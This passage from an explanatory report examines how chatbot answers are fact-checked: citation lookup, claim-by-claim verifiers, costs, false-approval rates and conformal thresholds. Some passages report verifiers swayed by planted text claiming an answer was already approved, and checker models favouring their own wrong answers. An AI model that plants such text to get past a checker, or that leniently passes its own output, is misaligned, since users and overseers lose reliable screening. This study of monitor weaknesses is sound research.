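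In one study, researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing reference in full. They checked the answers without using a language model. A program searched for each title in four indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar), and people reviewed the near matches. The program then tested whether the identifier led to the same paper, and compared the journal, year and authors with the paper's record.

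Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% cited a paper that none of the indexes contained. Another 12.0% gave a real title without a working identifier for it. One model combined the title of a real immunotherapy paper with the identifier of a paper on economics. The models declined to answer in 1.7% of cases. The remaining 30.9% gave a real title and a matching identifier, but only about half of these, or 14.9% of all responses, were correct in every detail. The usual mistake was in the author list, where models tended to get the first author right and invent the rest.

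The five models released in 2026 did better than older ones, with 35.3% of responses fabricated and 31.8% completely correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of completely correct responses of any model, at 54.6%, and GPT-5.5 reached 48.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. Of the answers it did give, 21.3% were fabricated.

These rates may be higher than users of current chatbots would see. The models couldn't search the web, and the newest dated from May 2026, so the study doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra. The passages may also have been unusually hard. In 50 of the 69, the published reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself fabricated, so a suitable real paper may not always have existed.

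Even so, the results strongly support lookup. Searching for the title and testing the identifier would have flagged about two-thirds of the responses, and comparing the other details would have caught a further 16%. A program could also repair many of the references instead of deleting them, by finding the real title and copying the authors, journal and identifier from the paper's record. Because 42.9% of the responses named a real paper, this repair could have nearly tripled the share of completely correct references.

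A live check would make more mistakes than the study did, because a person couldn't review every near match in time. It would also flag some real works that are missing from the indexes. Topaz and colleagues reduced this problem by searching beyond medical databases, and found 548 real works from other fields through OpenAlex.

### Real citations that don't support the claim

A reference can be correct in every detail and still not support the sentence that cites it. Topaz and colleagues didn't test for this. They note that several papers may support the same claim, and that judging how well a paper supports it takes an expert.

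In the invented answer about the agency, the chatbot cites a study as finding that complaints fell 12%. If no study has that title, a lookup can quickly expose the fake citation. But the study may exist and report that complaints fell 2%, or that they fell 12% at a different agency. The answer would then pass the lookup, because the title, authors and identifier would all be correct. Repairing references could make such errors harder to notice, because a wrong author or a dead link sometimes makes a reader suspicious.

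The Wolf River lawsuit against Google alleges the same kind of error. To catch such errors, a verifier has to get the text of each source and compare it with the claim, which takes far more work than finding a title in an index.

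## How truth is checked claim by claim, and at what cost

Google's claim about Wolf River at least came with sources that a verifier could read. Most sentences in a chatbot's answer have none, so a program that checks whether they are true has to find the evidence itself. Usually, a language model first splits the answer into atomic claims, then rewrites each one to make sense on its own. The program searches for evidence on each claim, a verifier judges whether the evidence supports it, and the program combines the verdicts.

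Researchers developed this procedure mostly to grade language models. Nobody waits for the result of a grading run, and small mistakes average out over many answers. An output check has to judge a single answer while the user waits.

### Three claims from the invented answer

The answer's first claim about the agency's director might read "appointed in 2019, the director…". A search for "the director was appointed in 2019" would return pages about other directors, so the model has to add the names of the person and the agency. Suppose the search then finds a December 2018 press release announcing the appointment and a news story about the director's first day in January 2019. Both sources are right, and the verifier has to decide whether "appointed in 2019" is close enough.

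The second claim is the quotation. If the model paraphrases the quoted words while splitting the answer, the program can no longer look them up. The model may also miss the quotation. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an answer quoted Admiral Chester Nimitz on courage inside a formatted letter. VeriScore, a checking system described below, found nothing in the answer to check. It is sensible to have the program copy out any quotations for lookup before the rest of the answer is split.

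The third claim splits into smaller ones about whether the study exists, which agency it covered and how far complaints fell. A lookup can settle only the first. Checking the others may take more than the sentence or two that a search engine usually shows from each page. The model might also shorten the claim to "complaints fell 12%". If the agency's own statistics show such a fall, the verifier will approve the claim even if the study found something else.

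Suppose the evidence supports the appointment date, does not contain the quotation, and shows that the study found a fall of only 2%. A grading system would report that one claim in three was supported, but an output check needs a verdict on each claim so that it can keep the date, delete the quotation and correct the figure.

### FActScore, SAFE and BAFE

Sewon Min and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with FActScore, which splits a biography into atomic facts, compares each with Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. FActScore doesn't rewrite the facts to stand alone, so it may have to check that Taylor Hackford directed "the film" with nothing to identify which film. It also relies on a single Wikipedia page. When a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly stated that Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, FActScore counted the fact as unsupported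 because it is on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead. A language model rewrites each claim to stand alone, checks that it is relevant to the question, writes five search queries and judges the claim against the results. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls to a model or search engine for a single claim: two to prepare it, five to write queries, five to search and one to judge.

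In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared both systems with their own, BAFE. BAFE first compares each fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the fact, a model rewrites the fact to stand alone and BAFE runs one Google search. For the comparison, three people with full internet access judged 786 facts from biographies, and the majority view counted as correct.

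| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

SAFE's time assumes that facts are checked one after another. Checking many at once would be much faster but cost the same.

BAFE's verdicts matched people's more often than SAFE's did, although BAFE runs at most one search per fact. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a Wikipedia page gives the whole context, while Google returns short extracts that can mislead. SAFE's five searches also returned many duplicates, and the extra text may have made its verifier less accurate. Biographies suit Wikipedia well, though, and BAFE's advantage might be smaller for the head of a minor public agency. BAFE also saves money by never rechecking a fact that the first stage approved, so it never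 corrects a mistaken approval from that stage.

Longer answers contain more claims, so they cost more to check, and a larger share of those claims are wrong. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, BAFE found support for 94.5% of the facts in those of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500 words. They attribute the decline mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned well. A developer can therefore reduce both errors and checking costs by having the chatbot write shorter answers.

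### Sixty calls for one answer

VeriScore, which Yixiao Song and colleagues published in 2024, extracts only claims that a reliable source could settle, and ignores opinions and advice. Rajendhran and colleagues counted its work on an average answer of 14 sentences. A model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, which takes 14 calls and produces 23 claims. Each claim then needs one search and one verdict:

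14 + 23 + 23 = 60 calls

This takes about 100 seconds. Searching accounts for roughly 21 of them, and running the models for the rest.

Their faster version, VeriFastScore, uses each of the 14 sentences as a search query, without first splitting the answer into claims, and collects about 186 short extracts. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then reads the extracts together with the whole answer and lists the claims and verdicts in one pass. Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on VeriScore's output. They report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. Their average times, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 seconds for VeriFastScore, give a ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure may be an average of the speedups for individual answers.

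VeriFastScore gives up some accuracy for its speed. It found the same claim and gave the same verdict as VeriScore in 66% of cases, gave a different verdict in 18%, and missed the claim in 15%. The two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.80 for whole answers and 0.94 for the averages of 12 language models. That agreement is good enough for ranking models, but less reassuring for deciding whether to release a particular sentence.

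VeriScore makes mistakes too, so VeriFastScore may be right in some of these disagreements. Rajendhran therefore checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand and found that 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong. In about three-quarters of these errors, VeriFastScore had approved a claim that the evidence didn't support. It also left out claims in 29% of the answers, and in half of those it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. A missed claim slightly distorts the score when answers are being graded, but it reaches the user unchecked when they are being screened before release.

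### Searching only when necessary

Zheng and colleagues found that when systems check an answer one claim at a time, between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links they retrieve for it are repeats. Their system, EAVer, groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for the whole group, it judges the claims without searching. Otherwise, it runs a search for the group and writes a short note on the results, which it can reuse for later claims.

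The best version of EAVer averaged 3.1 searches per answer, compared with 15.6 for VeriFastScore and 106.9 for SAFE. Its F1, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, was also higher than that of either system on both test sets. But it still marked 42% of the unsupported claims as supported on one set and 36% on the other, about the same as VeriFastScore. Claude Opus 4.8, without any searches, did so for 69% and 42%.

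EAVer was least accurate when it was moderately confident. It was right about 67% of those claims, compared with 85% of the claims it was highly confident about and 80% of those it had low confidence in. Zheng and colleagues suggest that claims in the middle group look deceptively familiar, which leads to vague searches. Their example is the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a page may mention both years, as with the two dates for the director's appointment.

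Models that state their confidence in words tend to overstate it. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, measure it in two other ways. The first uses the probabilities that the model gives to answering "true" (p_T) and "false" (p_F). In most cases,

certainty = |p_T − p_F|

For the second, the model writes some explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and others on the assumption that it is false. An entailment model then estimates how much they contradict each other:

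consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model with the correct information will write that the capital is Canberra whether it assumes the claim is true or false. When certainty and consistency are both high, the system gives a verdict without searching. When only one is high, it runs a targeted search, and when both are low, it searches repeatedly. With GPT-4o, this gave an F1 of 0.76 for detecting false claims that can only be checked by combining several facts, compared with 0.68 for SAFE. But with three explanations under each assumption, the system has to generate six texts and make 18 comparisons just to decide whether to search.

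*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered system. It first answers from memory and stops if a check of the answer's claims gives a high enough score. If not, it searches trusted sources on the subject, then the open web, and writes a new answer from what it finds. If the evidence still doesn't support that answer, the user gets an apology.

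The tiered system skipped searching for 20% of general questions. A separate model compared the system's answers with those of the same small model working alone. It preferred the tiered system's answers for 50% of the general questions and 83.7% of questions about who held a post in a given period. The second figure covers only 86 of the 150 planned questions because the researchers used up their search quota. The tiers don't help much when the question assumes something false. When asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, the system found reports of the 2022 win and wrongly confirmed that there had been a second.

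A developer can also decide how thoroughly to check an answer before starting. *BudgetVerify* (2026) describes a system that chooses between no check, a light check and a full check for each answer to a financial question. Across six models, the system did better than lightly checking every answer. It often matched or came close to fully checking every answer while using fewer tokens, because many easy answers were already right.

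### ElementCheck

Splitting sentences adds work and can change their meaning. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks most sentences whole and splits only the complicated ones. A language model first lists the pairs of people, things and dates that a sentence connects. In "A discovered B in 1970", for example, A and B form a pair. The program treats the pairs as links in a network and counts the steps between the two items furthest apart. If everything is connected and the count is three or less, the verifier judges the sentence whole.

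If the pairs in a sentence form unconnected networks, the verifier judges each pair separately, using the full sentence as context. This might happen if the answer gave the director's year of appointment and the study's result in one sentence. A sentence fails if the evidence contradicts any pair and passes if it supports them all. If some pairs remain unsettled, the system turns them into new claims, searches again and gives a second verdict.

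The main test used 5,020 sentences from 380 answers, with labels based on people's judgments. Using GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck needed 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer, compared with 45 and 34 for VeriScore and 125 and 94 for SAFE. Wang, Du and colleagues score the systems by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported sentences that a system passes and the share of unsupported ones that it catches. Guessing would score 50%. On the 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck and VeriScore both covered, ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%. That difference is too small to rank them, and ElementCheck used about 40% fewer model calls.

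The second search improves ElementCheck the most. Without it, and with every sentence judged pair by pair, ElementCheck caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences. Giving the verifier twenty search results instead of ten lowered this to 11%, which fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that more search results can make a verifier worse. Adding the second search raised the share caught to 52%, but 59% of sentences had to be rechecked. Judging simple sentences whole then cut rechecking to 21%, and the share caught rose slightly, to 56%. A narrow follow-up search seems to be a better use of money than a larger first one.

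How the system picks sentences for closer checking seems to matter less. In one test, several methods each selected 37% of sentences for pair-by-pair judgment. Balanced accuracy was 66.1% when the network selected the sentences, and between 65.1% and 65.7% when the system selected them by length, by number of items or at random.

### What checking costs with 2026 models

In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026), who work for the chatbot vendor CustomGPT.ai, report October prices for the judging step alone. They tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a commercial model that outputs only a verdict and a probability. Each was given 495 claims along with the evidence, so neither had to search. Astra cost $8.93 per 1,000 claims, and Jev cost less than five cents. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev. But Jev passed 46 of the 198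 unsupported claims while Astra passed only 28, an important difference for an output check.

They also combined the two by accepting Jev's verdict when Jev was confident and sending the remaining claims to Astra. If e is the share sent to Astra, the cost is

cost = cost of Jev + e × cost of Astra

The combination cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims, which implies that about a third of them went to Astra. Its balanced accuracy was 74.1%, and it passed 19% of the unsupported claims. Sending claims to Astra at random cost $2.81 and worked just as well, though the sample may have been too small to show a modest benefit from choosing by confidence. Random selection also almost matched the network in ElementCheck's test. OpenAI's interface doesn't return this kind of probability for Astra, which also rules out the certainty measure that Wang, Khalid and colleagues use.

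At these prices, judging the 23 claims in VeriScore's average answer would cost about 21 cents with Astra, 7 cents with the combination and 0.1 cents with Jev. The 23 searches would cost 1.7 cents at the rate Rajendhran and colleagues paid. Judging would cost about twelve times as much as searching if Astra did it, and about a sixteenth as much if Jev did. These figures exclude the cost of splitting the answer into claims.

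Search prices also vary widely. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write false or misleading news articles, then had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 check them with web searches. An article cost an average of 1.45 cents to write and 17.9 cents to check. Searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. At the rate Rajendhran and colleagues paid, the same searches would have cost about a third of a cent per article.

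The cost of a check also depends on how much evidence the model reads. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes a system that checks claims about images, in which GPT-5.1 reads about 11,000 tokens per claim at a cost of 1.3 cents. Astra cost 0.9 cents per claim in Do Rosario and Atef's test, where it read only 843 tokens. The price for GPT-5.1 includes a discount for jobs that can wait, so a live check would cost more.

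A small model with claim-by-claim checking can still match a larger model's accuracy for less money. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system that drafts a legal answer and checks each claim, using 4 + N model calls per round for an answer with N claims. With the small model GPT-5.4 mini, the system used almost ten times as many calls as a single unchecked draft, but cost only about three times as much. It got 77.8% of 185 legal questions right for about $2.45 in total. The larger GPT-5.4, answering in a single call, got 76.8% right for about $3.10.

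### Why copying is so much cheaper to check

Checking a 1,000-character answer for copied text with the Bloom filter described earlier takes fewer than 7,000 memory reads, which an ordinary computer can do in about a millisecond. GitHub's search through all the public code on its site is allowed 10 to 20 milliseconds. VeriScore takes 100 seconds, at least 5,000 times GitHub's limit. Running the searches and verdicts in parallel would cut the wait to perhaps a few seconds but would cost the same.

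Both lookup tools and language models can check citations, so the two can be compared more closely here. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per citation, and language models cost about a hundred times as much. Letting the models run their own searches multiplied their cost by another two to five without a matching gain in accuracy.

Lookup takes little computation because the developer does most of the processing in advance, when building the index, and the text to be checked is also the search query. To check whether a claim is true, a program must first identify what the sentence claims and about whom. It must then search without knowing which document contains the answer, or whether any does, and determine whether the results are enough to confirm or refute the claim. Most of this work must be repeated for each claim.

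A developer could save some of this work by storing verdicts on common claims. But a stored verdict can go out of date, and recognising a reworded claim still takes interpretation, as it does with Volokh's table of known falsehoods. Zheng and colleagues found that different search queries kept returning the same pages, so storing results by exact query would miss much of the repetition.

Cheaper models can reduce the cost of interpretation and judgment. Jev uses one for verdicts, and VeriFastScore uses a small model to both split the answer into claims and judge them. These models can't make each search cheaper or faster, although a system like EAVer can search less often. Searching took up 59% of VeriFastScore's time after it merged the other steps, compared with about 20% of VeriScore's. A small model could read the study about the agency's complaints in seconds for a fraction of a cent,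 but the program would still have to find a copy.

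## How often the checkers err, and what then reaches users

A verifier can misread the study about the agency's complaints even when it has a copy. It may approve a claim that the study doesn't support (a false approval) or flag one that it does (a false alarm). A false approval can harm the director, while a false alarm deprives the user of a good answer, so developers need to know the rate of each, not just a single accuracy figure. The number of errors that reach users also depends on how often the language model's answers are wrong before checking.

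### From error rates to released answers

Suppose a share p of a chatbot's answers are faulty, meaning that they contain something unsupported or false. The check releases a share f of the faulty answers, which is its false approval rate, and a share t of the sound ones. Its coverage, the share of all answers that it releases, is then

c = pf + (1 − p)t

The released risk is the share of released answers that are still faulty:

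released risk = pf/c

In *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured these quantities on 900 answers from RAGTruth, a public collection in which people marked the passages that the source documents don't support. At least one such passage appeared in 302 of the answers, so p was 33.6%.

The researchers tested the same small model, Ministral 14B, as a checker in two ways. In the first, the checker from their own software, Lightcap, had the model assess several things together, such as whether the answer fit the request, covered all of it and stayed within the sources. In the second, they asked the model only whether the sources supported every factual statement.

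| | Lightcap's checker | Plain support question |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers released | 291 of 302 (f = 96.4%) | 41 of 302 (f = 13.6%) |
| Sound answers released | 569 of 598 (t = 95.2%) | 400 of 598 (t = 66.9%) |
| Coverage | 96% | 49% |
| Released risk | 33.8% | 9.3% |

Without a check, 33.6% of the answers would have been faulty, and Lightcap's checker did no better. It released one answer that reversed who had informed whom and another that presented blank entries in a record as amenities. The plain question cut the share of faulty answers among those released to 9.3%, but it also withheld a third of the sound answers.

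Model size made little difference to Lightcap's checker, which released 301 of the faulty answers with a 3B model and 297 with an 8B one. The two checks differed in wording, format and number of criteria, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered. Instructions can affect other models too. Valjakka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's results as a detector changed greatly from one prompt to another, while Claude Opus 4.7's stayed fairly steady.

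Text inside the answer can also sway the verdict. In a side test, the checker approved 23 of 30 answers when given the plain question. It approved 27 when Alpay and Alpay added a statement that the answer had already been approved, but only 7 when they added a made-up verdict. The answers it had rejected at first were all sound, so this test couldn't show whether added text gets faulty answers approved.

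A far stronger model may have much the same trade-off. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, GPT-6 Astra passed 14% of the unsupported claims and, judging by its balanced accuracy, about 62% of the supported ones. These figures are close to those for the plain question to Ministral, though they aren't strictly comparable because the test used single claims from a different source.

### What changes when most answers are sound

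The share of answers that are faulty before checking can matter as much as the quality of the check. Alpay and Alpay's 900 answers included 300 descriptions written from database records, of which 185 were faulty. The plain support question released only 10% of these faulty descriptions, its best result on any type of task, but 26% of the descriptions it released were faulty because so many were faulty to start with. On ordinary questions, where only 50 of 300 answers were faulty, it released 16% of the faulty answers, but they made up only 4.8% of the answers it released.

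A developer with a good model will start from a much lower share. The following table changes only this share, p, and keeps the plain question's error rates (f = 13.6%, t = 66.9%).

| Faulty before the check | Coverage | Released risk | Share of withheld answers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.6% | 49% | 9.3% | 43% |
| 20% | 56% | 4.8% | 61% |
| 5% | 64% | 1.1% | 88% |
| 1% | 66% | 0.2% | 97% |

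If 5% of answers are faulty, a thousand answers include 50 faulty ones, and the check stops 43 of them. It also withholds 314 of the 950 sound answers, about seven for every faulty one it stops. That is a poor tradeoff for a shop's chatbot if the worst outcome is a wrong return date, but it may be a good one for answers that accuse somebody of a crime.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of a verifier because it counts withholding a correct phone number and releasing a false accusation as equal mistakes, which few developers would do. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that a useful verifier must be more accurate than always giving the more common verdict. If 10% of the candidate answers are wrong, approving everything is right 90% of the time. If 5% are wrong, approving everything is right 95% of the time, while the plain support question is right only 68% of the time. Yet using the support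 question cuts the released risk from 5% to about 1%.

According to *HALLMARK*, if 2% of citations are fabricated, a checker can catch most of them and still be unusable because more than 19 in 20 of its flags are false alarms. Among the stand-alone tools that caught at least 80% of fabricated citations, bibtex-updater had the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged 8% of the genuine citations in the benchmark's final test. At a 2% fabrication rate, about four in five of its flags would be wrong even if it caught every fake. A person can clear a false flag in a minute or so, but an automatic filter would delete the genuine citation.

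### Long answers give a checker more chances to err

A check that works claim by claim makes many decisions about each answer. VeriScore, for example, finds 23 claims in an average one. Suppose that all 23 are true, and that the verifier wrongly flags a true claim 5% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²³ = 69%

A developer who blocks every answer with a flagged claim would then lose more than two-thirds of the completely correct answers of that length. To lose only 5% of them, the verifier's false alarm rate would have to be about 0.2% per claim. BAFE agreed with people on 89% of facts. At that rate, it would judge all 23 facts in such an answer correctly only about 7% of the time.

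Real errors are probably not independent. A verifier that misreads one document may flag several claims that depend on it, so the alarms would cluster in fewer answers and the 69% would drop. It could drop to 5% if the verifier flagged either every claim in an answer or none.

Deleting only the flagged claims does less damage to correct answers, since it removes about one claim in 23 on average, but it lets more false claims through. Suppose an answer has three false claims and the verifier independently misses each one 20% of the time. Blocking the answer after any flag releases it only if the verifier misses all three, which happens 0.8% of the time. Deleting flagged claims leaves at least one false claim in the answer 49% of the time.

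### Comparisons of detectors

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) contains some of the most careful comparisons. Most of the researchers work at Amazon, which sells a grounding check, but they tested general methods rather than Amazon's product. On HaluEval, a collection whose wrong answers a model had written on request, a small model trained as a detector reached an F1 of 99.6%. On three collections of errors that models had made naturally, no method reached an F1 of 70%.

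Planted errors are evidently much easier to detect than the errors models make on their own, so a check tested on planted errors will look better than it is. OpenAI's test on financial filings may have this problem, because it used statements that OpenAI wrote for the test.

To build TRIVIA+, one of the natural collections, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues gathered answers to questions with long source documents and had people label every sentence. A carefully worded prompt to Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, catching 82% of the faulty answers. Of its flags, 60% were right, for an F1 of 69%. For sources longer than 5,000 characters, its F1 fell to 62%, and every other method's F1 fell further. Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024, so a current model might do better. HaluGate's F1 of 59% is for single tokens, which are harder to judge than whole answers.

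People also found the task hard. Individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time, so the benchmark combined the votes of several. Using a language model to supply the labels saves money but distorts the results. One detector, a language model prompted with a few worked examples, had an F1 of 69% against the human labels and 93% against labels from a language model. The second score is higher mostly because the two language models made the same mistakes.

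Companies that sell detectors have published less cautious comparisons. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested seven tools on 483 answers to questions from healthcare professionals. Its own tool correctly classified 94.4% of the answers as containing hallucinations or not, while the other six scored between 53.6% (Vectara) and 62.3% (AWS). Blue Guardrails notes that flagging every answer would be right about 45% of the time. Approving every answer would therefore be right about 55% of the time, more often than Vectara's tool was. This may be partly because Blue Guardrails set some rival tools' thresholds to maximise F1 rather than accuracy. It also built the benchmark, so it had more opportunity than its competitors to design a tool suited to the test.

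Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* also ranks the company's own model first, with a score of 0.77. MiniCheck, a detector from Bespoke Labs, is second at 0.75, followed by Microsoft at 0.65, Vectara at 0.63 and Google at 0.50.

*HalluGuard* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 75.7% for its own small detector, behind MiniCheck at 77.4% and about level with GPT-4o at 75.9%. All the finished detectors and general models it lists fall between 74% and 78%. MiniCheck leads one table and nearly leads another, but in Blue Guardrails' test it had an F1 of only 22–24% at locating hallucinated passages, about the same as Microsoft's and Google's tools. That test was harder because it used long medical documents and required finding the exact passage, not just judging a claim. A detector's rank on somebody else's documents is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a developer's own.

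*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on whether a court decision supports a legal claim, and found them better at spotting claims that the decision contradicted than claims it didn't mention. The model glm-4.7 wrongly approved 1.2% of the contradicted claims, the lowest rate of the seven, but 9.6% of the unmentioned ones. This weakness can hurt people whom a chatbot falsely accuses. Court records rarely state that somebody was never convicted of fraud, so they usually don't contradict an invented conviction and simply don't mention it.

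A checker can also flag a real citation as fabricated because the source is missing from its database. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) looked at genuine legal citations missing from CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them as hallucinated. Claude Code running on Opus 4.8, which tried to find the cited opinions by searching for their content, flagged 11%.

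### Two verifiers, two verdicts

In September 2026, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited Reddit Answers, which uses AI to summarise discussions on the forum site Reddit. The audit split some answers into atomic claims and checked 2,000 of these claims against users' comments. For each claim, it tried the comments that the answer quoted, then those the answer listed as sources without quoting, and finally the eight most similar comments from the retrieved discussions that the answer hadn't used. A claim counted as unsupported only if none of these comments supported it.

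MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims and GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. MiniCheck also flagged most of the claims that GPT-4o-mini flagged, but GPT-4o-mini flagged fewer than a third of those that MiniCheck flagged. If Reddit deleted every claim that either verifier flagged, it would remove more than three times as many as if it deleted only those that both flagged.

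The two verifiers agreed moderately on comments quoted in the answer (a kappa of 0.42) and hardly at all on comments the answer hadn't used (0.09). Goyal and colleagues suggest that heavy paraphrasing and support spread over several comments make such claims hard to judge. They had no human verdicts on the claims, so they can't determine which verifier was more accurate. The real share of unsupported claims could lie outside the 8.7% to 31.1% range, since both verifiers can miss the same fault or raise the same false alarm.

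The ranking of subjects changed less between verifiers. Both flagged the largest share of claims in answers about finance, at 37.5% and 13.5%. A developer could reasonably use either verifier to find which subjects need more work, but the choice between them would greatly change what users see.

### Rewriting and rechecking

Some systems send a failed answer back to a language model for rewriting, as Microsoft's does. If the system then checks the rewrite, a faulty answer gets another chance to pass. Suppose that rewriting never fixes the fault, and that each version has a 13.6% chance of slipping past the check, independently of the others. After the original and two rewrites, the chance that one has passed is

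1 − (1 − 0.136)³ = 35.5%

Rewriting fixes some faults and can introduce others, so its net effect depends on how many of each. Alpay and Alpay measured this effect, though on answers that had already passed a check. A 3B model answered 100 questions whose answers are short passages in a supplied article, and Lightcap's checker approved 65 of its answers. A 14B model then revised each approved answer, and the revision replaced the original only if the checker approved it too.

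The revisions turned nine right answers into wrong ones and three wrong answers into right ones. In general,

change in released risk = (new errors − corrections) / number of answers

which here is (9 − 3)/65, or 9.2 percentage points. The share of wrong answers rose from 18.5% to 27.7%. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 19.6 points, so revision could have made things slightly better or doubled the error rate.

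The scoring was also strict. One revision expanded a year into the full date, which the article supported, but it counted as wrong because it no longer matched the expected answer. Other revisions contained real mistakes that the checker approved, such as leaving out one of the two countries the question asked for. Alpay and Alpay ran two more rounds of revision, with no net improvement. An 8B model introduced four errors and corrected seven, then the 14B model introduced seven and corrected four, which returned the error rate to 27.7%.

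If a check's false alarm rate is low enough, rewriting only the answers that fail it may fix more wrong answers for each right one it spoils, because a larger share of those answers are wrong. But in the example above with 5% faulty answers, 88% of those that fail the plain support question are sound, so a system that rewrote them all would mostly be editing sound answers.

### Why a verifier may share the model's mistakes

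A verifier trained on data similar to the chatbot's training data may accept the same falsehoods, make the same reasoning errors, or misread a sentence in the same way.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had produced each answer. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was as a judge and how easy its wrong answers were to accept. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still consistently higher when the answer was its own.

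Using a different model should therefore help, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them, and found that wrong answers from stronger models were harder to reject. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to catch. A strong model that misses a case early in its reasoning tends to continue consistently from the mistake, so its answer looks good. RAGTruth's answers came from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so a check that released 13.6% of the faulty ones may release a larger share of a current model's. The table of released risks above therefore probably understates them.

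Requiring more approvals can eventually stop helping, and *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains why. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of getting past the verifier. If the system releases an answer only after k approvals, the share of wrong answers that survive is the average of αᵏ, which can be much larger than the kth power of the average α.

Here is an invented example that matches the false approval rate of 13.6%. Suppose the verifier always accepts 10% of the wrong answers, because they fall in a blind spot, and accepts each of the others 4% of the time:

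f = 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 13.6%

With the blind spot, a second approval reduces f only to 10.1%, and no number of further approvals can bring it below 10%. If the risk were the same for every wrong answer, a second approval would reduce f to 0.136², or 1.8%. Requiring each extra approval also withholds more sound answers. The same calculation applies to different verifiers if they share a blind spot. The paper concludes that developers should measure a verifier on errors made by the model it will check, because a verifier that is excellent at catching random errors can be poor at catching that model's errors.

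Measuring false approvals also requires someone to look at what the check released. An audit of flagged claims can reveal false alarms but can't reveal what the verifier missed. The study described in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) dealt with this by sampling 300 claims that its verifier had accepted as supported. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged them again and agreed on 289. A clinical expert then reviewed a random 89 of those 289 and all 11 of the disputed claims, without seeing either model's verdict. If the expert finds a errors among the 89 and b among the 11, a simple estimate of the share of accepted claims that are wrong is

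(289 × a/89 + b) / 300

The expert reviewed far fewer than 300 claims, but these included all of the most suspicious ones. GPT-5.4 used the same retrieved passages as the original verifier, so it could not detect when a passage was the wrong one. The expert judged whether each claim was clinically correct and could also catch those retrieval errors.

### Removing claims until a stated error rate holds

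Labels from people can also help a developer choose the threshold. A conventional cut-off such as 0.7 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate, and *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) warns that the same threshold might catch 90% of hallucinations in one dataset and 60% in another. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to set the threshold so that a stated error rate holds. Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows:

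1. The developer collects n questions like those that users will ask. The model answers them, and a language model splits each answer into claims.
2. People label every claim as acceptable or not.
3. A program scores each claim. In the most promising version, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number that contain the claim.
4. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold at which all the claims that remain are acceptable.
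5. It sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the error rate that the developer will tolerate.
6. For each new answer, the system deletes every claim that scores below this threshold and merges the rest into readable text.

With 50 labelled answers and α = 0.2, the program takes the 41st threshold. A new answer has a threshold of its own, which nobody knows. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 50, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st is 41/51, or just over 80%, and in that case everything the system keeps is acceptable. So

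P(every remaining claim is acceptable) ≥ 1 − α

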